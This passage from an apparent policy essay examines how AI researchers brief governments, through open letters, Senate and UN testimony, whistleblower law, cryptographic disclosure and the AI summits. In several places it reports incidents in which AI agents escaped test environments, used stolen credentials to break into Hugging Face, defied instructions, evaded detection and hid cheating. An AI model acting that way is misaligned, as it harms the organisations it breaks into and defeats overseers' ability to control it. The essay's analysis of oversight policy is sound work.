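Hinton and Bengio signed this letter too, but they have signed so many that an official learns less from their names than from the involvement of security researchers. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed, said the drafters had consulted people in both AI and computer security, as Riehl (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Nearly 70 of the signatories were Canadian, about one in six of the 420 reported in EFE's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026).

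The official positions closest to the letter's subject came before it, so they weren't replies to it. Four days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate testing and release, with a way to report incidents. In September, 22 countries led by Norway and Finland had signed a call for mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and work towards international verification, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). The scientists were therefore adding expert support to an idea that several governments already favoured, which is more promising than asking for a pause that no government wanted.

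Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are not a sign of existential risk. Reuters' description of some of the test environments as inadequately secured lends support to this view. But his diagnosis is also a good argument for the letter's main request, since engineers usually deal with repeated failures by setting a standard and recording each breach.

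LeCun and Bengio disagree about what happens once developers have fixed the engineering. Bengio stresses that the agents acted against instructions, tried to avoid detection and altered their answers to hide cheating. He also expects that some AI systems will almost certainly become able to get through human defences if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment. Better containment would then gain time, but on LeCun's view it may be most of the solution. The incidents can't settle this because they involved weak containment, so they don't show how an agent would do against strong containment. A developer could learn more by paying outside experts to build the best test environment they can and letting its newest agents try to get out.

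### Testimony to the US Senate

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He proposed a new agency that would license AI models above some level of capability and withdraw the licence of any company that broke its safety rules. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, also wanted an agency, but with independent scientists involved. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

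The same subcommittee heard Bengio, Russell and Amodei in July. Amodei warned that within two to three years AI could let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. His testimony was useful because senators could later check whether the danger had appeared in the time he gave. In May 2025 Anthropic put extra safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model gave substantial help with biological weapons.

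In September 2023, the senators who led the hearings, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, proposed an independent body to license advanced models. Congress did not pass the proposal. In October, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, before a different committee. Senator Ted Cruz asked how a heavy-handed system of prior government approval would affect America's chances of winning the AI race, and Altman replied that it would be disastrous. A licence is a form of prior approval, so this was close to the opposite of his advice two years earlier. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant a lighter sort of licence the first time. Either way, a senator who relied on his expertise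 would have received advice that changed in line with Congress's own interest in licensing. A committee can reduce this problem by inviting witnesses who have no financial interest in the outcome and by asking returning witnesses what has changed.

### Testimony to the UN Security Council

The Security Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member, though any of its five permanent members can veto them. It first discussed AI in July 2023. At that meeting, China warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) records that LeCun took part in a meeting in December 2024. The session of 23 September 2026 was the first specifically on the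 safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the session.

Bengio asked for AI to be regulated much like new medicines. A developer would have to show independent experts that a model was safe to train, and later that it was safe to release. Frontier developers would need a licence and liability insurance, and would have to report every security incident. He also asked governments to agree on a definition of an AI incident, share reports, and make agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design.

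How strict the licence would be depends on what evidence of safety the experts require. Bengio told the Council that the companies have no convincing technical solutions to the catastrophic risks they admit. If he is right and the experts demand convincing proof, no company could get permission to train a model that carried those risks, and the licence would work as a moratorium. If the experts accept good test results, most companies might pass. Insurance would give companies a reason to take care, because insurers would charge careless ones more to cover ordinary accidents. But an insurer cannot easily price a catastrophe that has never happened and would bankrupt it.

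Three company heads also spoke. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them safe, according to Xinhua. This sounds close to Bengio's standard but leaves open who judges the evidence. He also told the Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and check one another's commitments, along with common tests for misuse and loss of control.

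Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that was among the organisations the escaped agents had broken into. He thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, and called for more open-source tools and for companies to share full records of what their agents do. He also warned against basing decisions on science-fiction imagery and fear. But he joined the other three in asking for better reporting of incidents. Agreement among a campaigning scientist, two rival developers and the victim of a break-in makes better reporting a fairly safe place for governments to start.

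The governments agreed on less. The table summarises the main positions, drawn from Borenstein and Peltz, ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) and the Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* by 尚 and 谭 (2026).

| Country | What its representative told the Council |
|---|---|
| France | AI should not develop faster than people's ability to understand and control it, and countries should write rules together through the UN. |
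| Britain | Britain will put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. |
| United States | Worries about control are no reason to pause AI or to create new global governance. |
| China | Every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and none should form blocs or seek "digital hegemony". |
| Russia | People must keep control of AI, but each state should decide how, and governments should talk by consensus. |
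| Liberia | Hesitation today could lead to a catastrophe. |

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the company heads' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." Their testimony at least gave him public support for something he wanted to do. The American position was already fixed, since Trump had rejected controls the day before. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of even China's leader, Xi Jinping. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026).

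The United States and Russia both want to keep decisions about controls at home, and either could veto a binding resolution. Britain's choice of the G20, a forum of large economies, avoids the veto, but the disagreement would remain because the G20 works by consensus and all these countries except Liberia belong to it. At an invitation-only meeting at UN headquarters that week, the Canadian ambassador David Lametti suggested that smaller countries could put pressure on developers by acting together as customers, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*.

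### Private briefings

ControlAI, a London campaign group with close ties to Leahy and Alfour, tries to brief legislators one at a time. Leticia García Martínez, who ran many of the meetings, described them in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She found that few knew much about AI risk, and many admitted it. This fits Alfour's claim that most policymakers have never heard the argument about extinction.

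The group then asks legislators to support a public statement that cites the 2023 sentence on extinction and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. The 2023 open letter was useful long after it had left the news, because a campaigner with no scientific reputation could use it to show a legislator which scientists shared her worry.

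But the number of supporters is a poor measure of how many legislators ControlAI has persuaded. Those who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more worried than those who don't reply, and some might have signed without a briefing. Signing also carries little political risk, particularly for members of the Lords, who never face an election. The two houses at Westminster have well over 1,400 members, so 100 supporters would be about 7% of them even if none came from the other legislatures. ControlAI also chooses what to count and when to publish it. The government had promised a bill in 2024 and still hadn't introduced one when the group announced its hundredth supporter.

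The group could learn more by listing legislators, inviting a randomly chosen half first, and comparing the two halves' later speeches, questions and votes. It would have to count those who refused as part of the invited half, or that half would again be weighted towards people who were already worried.

Even a successful ControlAI briefing mostly conveys published arguments. When Anthropic and OpenAI reported their cryptographic findings to the US government, officials learned something they could not have read anywhere. Campaigners can't supply that kind of information, but they can explain to legislators why it matters and what to ask the people who have it.

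### Does evidence change what officials do?

Economists have tested how officials respond to research on subjects other than AI. Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini worked with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities for *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). In one experiment, many mayors and other officials gave up tickets in a prize draw to get the results of studies on early childhood programmes. They valued large studies more than small ones and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings.

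The second experiment tested whether mayors act on research findings. The researchers invited a randomly chosen group of mayors to a short session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. More than a year later, they asked the municipalities whether they were sending such letters. Informing mayors had raised the probability by 10 percentage points. This is a large effect for a single meeting, and the random choice of mayors makes it much better evidence than ControlAI's count.

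For *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops to estimate the effect of a development programme, then showed them a study's results and asked again. Participants moved their estimates further towards the results when these were better than expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were, so an imprecise finding could change their estimates about as much as a precise one.

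The Brazilian mayors seem to have done better, since they preferred large studies. But choosing the better of two studies is easier than judging how much a single result should change your mind. An AI researcher can help by stating the uncertainty in the main message. "These systems will probably be able to do this in one to four years" is harder to misread than "two years" with a margin of error in a footnote.

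Both experiments apply only partly to AI. A tax reminder is cheap, a mayor can order it without asking anyone, and earlier trials had shown that it works. A licensing law for frontier AI is expensive and meets organised opposition, and nobody can run a trial to test whether it prevents catastrophes. The Brazilian result therefore gives some reason to expect that a briefing will lead a ministry to open an incident hotline or a hospital to rehearse working without computers, but little reason to expect that it will lead to a treaty.

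The bias towards good news may matter more. If it also applies to AI, officials will respond more to a company's promise of economic growth than to an equally well-supported warning. But Vivalt and Coville studied estimates of how well programmes work, and a minister may treat a threat to national security quite differently from disappointing results from a school grant.

### Warnings and incidents

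In September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers in the UN General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Warnings alone don't explain this increase, since ChatGPT came out two months after the 2022 debate and hundreds of millions of people have started using AI since then.

When Bengio first briefed the Security Council, on 24 September 2025, he was already warning about loss of control. Members talked instead about military misuse, digital inequality and the need for global rules, according to CADE Project's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. A year later, after the incidents, he briefed the Council again, at a session devoted to the risks of increasingly capable systems. The speaker and the forum were the same, so something other than his warning probably accounts for most of the change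 in focus. The incidents are the obvious explanation, but by 2026 the models were also more capable, and France had chosen the subject.

Warnings may still have determined which policies governments turned to once they were paying attention. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that when a crisis or a change of government creates an opening, officials often adopt ideas that specialists have spent years developing. Licensing fits this pattern so far, since Altman proposed it in 2023 and Bengio brought it back to the Council in 2026. A letter that seems to fail may help prepare a proposal for a later crisis, though the researchers who sign it can't know that at the time.

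Neither the warnings nor the incidents changed the US government's main position, and Kratsios argued against global governance of AI in both years. A smaller idea made more progress. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Borenstein and Peltz.

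## Employers, secrecy and money: what limits what researchers can say

The company staff who know most about frontier models are often the least free to talk about them. Their contracts limit what they may reveal, many own shares in the company, and they can lose their jobs for talking to the wrong outsider.

### What the contracts forbid

A confidentiality clause forbids staff to share information that the company has not made public. Companies have an ordinary reason for this, since a rival could save months by learning how they trained a model. A non-disparagement clause, which mainly protects the company's reputation, forbids staff to criticize the company even when they use only public facts.

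In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement with no end date. The agreement also forbade them to say that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at the company, refused, though he estimated that the shares he could lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

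Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents with his signature that contained the threat. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI was telling former staff that it would not enforce the agreements. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

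The ban on mentioning the agreement was probably worse for governments than the ban on criticism. A senator who heard no complaints from OpenAI's former staff could not have known that some of them were silent because of a contract.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. They asked the companies to:

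1. drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
2. give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
3. let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not punish anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would judge whether the other routes had failed. The signatories said they needed it because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and much of what worried them was legal.

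### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has dealt with part of that problem by protecting some employees who report a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In May 2025, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

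| | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with power to act |
| **EU directive** | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public in limited circumstances |
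| **Federal bill** | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a supervisor |

SB 53's protection against retaliation is stronger than it first appears. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

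California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee has to judge whether her evidence reaches that level before she knows whether the law protects her. The law's whistleblower protections don't cover a product engineer who happens to find an alarming test result, though an older California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking.

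The EU's rules cover more people and sometimes allow them to go to the press, for instance when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. They offer much less to someone in San Francisco with an American employer and contract. The federal bill would help that person, and would stop companies from using contracts to waive its protections. The bill lapses if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

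None of the three gives staff a protected right to talk to private evaluators such as METR, which are often the outsiders best able to understand what staff know.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its escaped agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. The company brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact there. OpenAI later dismissed him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

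On 9 October OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The company called the dismissals a response to a "breach of trust" and denied that they were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information was involved.

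Korbak wrote on X that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it gave no details. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say that the company was still working out its policies for such an investigation while the investigation was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood.

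Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. Korbak and colleagues say that she asked the IT department to end her access when she no longer needed it, that IT did not, and that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about less monitorable model designs to the news site The Information.

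OpenAI says its policies are clear, but the researchers say the company was still developing them. OpenAI could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing its August rules on contact with METR. Balesni's belief that the company fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests is harder to check, because it concerns a motive. Wang's case at least shows that there was a real lapse to find, though by her account the IT department was mostly responsible.

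Whoever is right, an employee who sees three colleagues lose their jobs, and can't tell which rule they broke, will avoid anything that resembles what they did. The letter therefore asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to honour Altman's public promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. That access would be less useful without people like Korbak, because evaluators would still need someone to explain which of thousands of documents matter.

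### Leave, or speak from inside

The day before OpenAI's statement, the news site Transformer published Bengio's open letter to the staff of frontier companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He addressed it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admits that he played down the dangers of his own research for years because he needed to believe that it was harmless.

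His case for leaving is that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main aim of shipping the next model. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026 and told Time about colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own part of it safe.

Bengio concedes that people inside AI companies have far more information and resources than the public, which matters a great deal if the aim is to inform governments. A researcher who resigns can criticise her old employer more easily, but she is usually still bound by confidentiality, and what she knows will soon be out of date at the pace of AI progress METR has measured. A company that loses its most worried staff may also have fewer people willing to object to a risky release.

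Bengio also has a stake in the advice. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that will not scheme against people, and his letter invites readers to join such work. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. The advice may still be good for a researcher whose company does not act on her warnings.

Staff have also spoken out together without resigning. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them worked at OpenAI. They included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which makes it hard to punish a junior researcher for signing.

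But the statement contained opinions and no confidential facts. Staff can apparently say a good deal about what governments should do, but they can't share the test results behind their views. Officials already have plenty of opinions about AI, and the results would be more useful to them.

### Who pays for the expertise

Governments could turn to academics instead, but companies have hired many of them and fund others. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Those who stay in universities often rely on companies for grants, computing power or early access to models. Professors who will need access again have a reason to soften their criticism of the companies that provide it.

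Medicine has better evidence than AI on how sponsorship affects research. In 2017, a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that studies paid for by manufacturers were about 27% more likely to report that a drug or device worked than studies with other funding. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the gap. Sponsors may influence results by choosing which questions to study, which would be hard for an official to notice in any single paper.

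*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen raised agenda-setting, meaning companies' influence over which problems officials consider. Thirteen raised lobbying and other advocacy, ten raised the capture of academic research, and nine raised control of information by companies. The experts mainly feared that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals, whereas a common suspicion is that companies want strict licences to keep rivals out.

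The study maps how capture could happen, but seventeen people's impressions can't establish how often it does. Documents are better evidence. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had privately argued to EU officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. The European Parliament's version of the AI Act did not classify them that way. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same thing, so OpenAI's own influence is unclear, but it privately asked for lighter rules while Altman was publicly calling for regulation.

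Companies and their leaders also fund political groups. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

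Critics make a similar charge against the philanthropists who fund work on catastrophic risk. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had also invested in Anthropic. The critics thought the fellows were drawing Congress away from present harms, such as biased software, and towards speculative disasters and licences that would suit the leading companies. Horizon said it did not tell fellows what positions to take.

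Horizon's reply may well be true, but it does not answer the charge, because a funder who pays only people already worried about catastrophe has no need to instruct them. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, got most of its wealth from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. A few rich donors have therefore strongly influenced which warnings reached officials.

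I would not treat company money and donor money as equal, since a donor without an AI product gains less from a particular rule than a company does. But Moskovitz's investment shows that some donors also have a financial interest in AI. Avoiding company money also tends to increase dependence on donors. For example, METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and relies on donations. A legislator can at least ask every witness who pays them, and make sure that the witnesses on a panel aren't all paid by the same source.

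### When silence is justified

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are the best recent case for withholding details. Naming the weak methods now would show attackers where to look while most of the world still depends on those methods. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so no software update can repair them. Organisations have to replace the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards that rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their switch to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

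The public learned of the problem in stages:

- **30 November:** Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum standards themselves, which is a separate finding.
- **2 December:** The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged owners of national security systems to speed up their switch, citing discoveries it did not describe. It and two other US bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and eight technology companies backed the advice, as Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.
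- **3 December:** Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to methods in use.
- **5 December:** Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had made the discoveries.

Telling the government first gave the owners of the most sensitive systems a head start, while everyone else got a warning that did not reveal the method. The head start may be short, because two companies found weaknesses separately and a third could too. The companies point out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones. Secrecy also can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and will decrypt once the method becomes known.

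According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, neither the two companies nor the US government has said which cryptographic standards are affected, or whether the flaws break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Outsiders therefore can't check the assurance that there is no immediate threat. They also can't check the companies' claim that they reported the flaws promptly, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery.

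Britain's confirmation helps somewhat, but its cyber agency learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels and referred questions about the secrecy back to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Anthropic's paper of 30 November got a much better check because it was public. Independent cryptographers could examine it, and within days they judged the attack impractical.

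Because the finding was secret, rumours spread about it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply, and that a US official reassured people that they "don't need to hoard food".

The NSA is also an awkward agency to confide in, because it breaks codes as well as protecting American ones. A weakness that endangers American banks may be useful to it abroad. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. He wants the government to speak through NIST, the civilian agency that sets encryption standards, rather than through the NSA.

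The history of encryption gives some support to both trust and suspicion. In the 1970s IBM researchers designing a US encryption standard discovered a powerful method of attack and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Outsiders suspected that the agency had planted a weakness in the design. When academics rediscovered the attack around 1990, they found that the standard resisted it unusually well. But documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had worked to weaken a later standard for generating random numbers, and NIST withdrew that standard the next year.

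The NSA may soon have more control over what researchers can say. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post). The same sources said the agency was considering security clearances for people who do such work, and a right to see important findings first. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". The joint statement he had endorsed a day earlier expressed more caution about such restrictions, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

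If researchers held security clearances, one who now keeps a finding quiet because she agrees with her employer could be prosecuted for describing it to a foreign government or a university colleague, even if she had come to think the secrecy was doing harm. A time limit would make the secrecy easier to defend, but the companies' statement gives no date. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Replacing cryptography takes longer than that, but the companies could tie publication to how far the replacement has progressed.

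## The four AI summits: how they were run and what governments agreed

At each AI summit, dozens of governments meet company heads and researchers for a few days and endorse a joint text, so researchers can try to persuade many governments at once. According to a Time article published during the fourth summit, the series began as a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI, but the text they endorsed at that summit doesn't contain the word "risk".

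### How a summit works

The host country chooses the theme, sets the agenda and decides whom to invite. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) called the series improvised in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a 30-author policy memo from just before the Paris summit. They warned that the format depends on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly and get others to make commitments. They also expected later hosts to know less about the safety of advanced AI than the first ones did.

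Diplomats and experts usually work out the final document of an international conference over several weeks. According to Worldcrunch, only a few disputed passages remain in brackets for leaders to settle when they arrive. The AI summits have left even less to the last minute. The European Commission needs the approval of the EU's member states before it can endorse a declaration, even one without legal force. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the Commission received this approval for the Paris summit on the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened.

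The timetable for New Delhi was similar. In mid-January 2026 the Commission announced that it intended to enter discussions on a declaration, according to a record from the Austrian Parliament (2026). The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft of 10 February, is almost word for word the text governments adopted later that month, with the letters A, B and C as placeholders for country names.

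Scientists who speak at a summit are therefore too late to change what governments endorse there. They would have to reach the negotiators weeks earlier, when the drafts are confidential and scientists may not know who is writing them.

After each summit, the host's officials go back to other work and the next host starts again with its own theme. The series has no permanent staff, so nobody has the job of checking whether governments did what they promised. Velasco and colleagues wanted a small core team to stay on from one summit to the next, and the previous, current and next hosts to plan together.

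### Bletchley Park, November 2023

In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested that Britain hold a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Britain held a summit in 2023, on a narrower subject. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the aim as identifying the next steps for the safe development of frontier AI.

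The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. No government at the summit refused to endorse it, and New Zealand joined a year later. The governments agreed that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This harm could come from misuse or from losing control of a system, and the governments were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

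The governments' promises were much weaker than their description of the risks. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, and accepted that national policies might differ. The words "as appropriate" let each government decide to do nothing. This loose wording probably made it easier for the United States and China to endorse the same text. But the text was useful, because an official in Beijing or Washington who wanted to work on catastrophic risk could now point out that their own government had recognised it.

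The agreement between the United States and China did not extend to testing. On the second day, ten countries and the EU met leaders of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to discuss testing new models. China was not among the countries present, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

Researchers joined ministers and company staff in round-table discussions on the first day, but they gained more from two decisions that let scientists keep informing governments after the summit. Governments backed a report on the state of the science led by Bengio, as a British minister told the UK Parliament, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute.

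### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit. They kept safety on the agenda and gave equal weight to innovation and inclusivity (sharing AI's benefits fairly with poorer countries and disadvantaged groups).

Leaders and ministers endorsed separate texts, both reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU met by video and adopted the Seoul Declaration. In it they supported safety institutes and recognised that frontier developers have a particular responsibility, but did not mention catastrophic or severe harm.

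The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement with the most specific language on severe risk in any of the summit texts. One example was a model that could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model with the ability or tendency to "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

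The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions. A model might cross the threshold for biological weapons if it let a beginner complete a laboratory step that normally takes an expert. Agreed thresholds would have given governments something to test for and a reason to act when a model crossed one.

The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that nations had "signed up to developing proposals" on assessing risks, but the ministers had agreed only to "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. Two years later, agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and tried to avoid detection, which is close to the danger the ministers had described. Governments still had no common threshold for acting on it.

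China endorsed neither text, and neither contains an explanation for its absence. The leaders' group was the same ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing without China at Bletchley. Chinese representatives attended the ministers' meetings, but China was "not part of the agreements", according to MLex (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are missing from the ministers' list too, though the EU's endorsement partly covers Ireland. China's absence mattered more because it has many of the world's frontier developers.

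Science had a larger place in the Seoul texts than in those from Bletchley. Ministers had an interim version of Bengio's report and asked for the final one before the Paris summit. In a statement on safety science annexed to its declaration, the leaders' group set out plans for an international network to share research and testing methods. Sixteen companies also made safety promises about frontier AI. China's government made no such promise at Seoul, but the UK government noted that Chinese companies were among the signatories.

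### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India. France wanted to widen the agenda and attract investors, and it announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

The signatories' priorities included access to AI for poorer countries, open and trustworthy systems, competition between companies, the future of work, and the environment. For the first time at a summit, participants discussed how much energy AI uses. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Chile, founded a platform to support AI in the public interest, according to Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Italy approved the statement but told its EU partners that it needed more details about the platform before deciding whether to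 join.

On safety, the signatories praised the first two summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", which covers problems such as fake news. They did not mention catastrophic harm, biological weapons or loss of control, and they did not include the proposals on thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready.

A smaller omission shows how easily preparatory work can be lost. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The group met for seven months to find points of consensus for a map of AI governance, showing who deals with what and where the gaps are. The draft in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable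 Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which EU officials circulated three days before the summit, still had a sentence about the mapping. The final version left it out, and participants merely took note of discussions in other forums.

Scientists had their own conference at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris on 6 and 7 February. EU member states approved the joint statement on the evening of the first day, so the scientists' conclusions could hardly have influenced the wording.

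The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a copy of the statement that lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action reported 61 countries. Digital Watch's list has 73 entries, but these include companies and research institutes, and Estonia appears twice.

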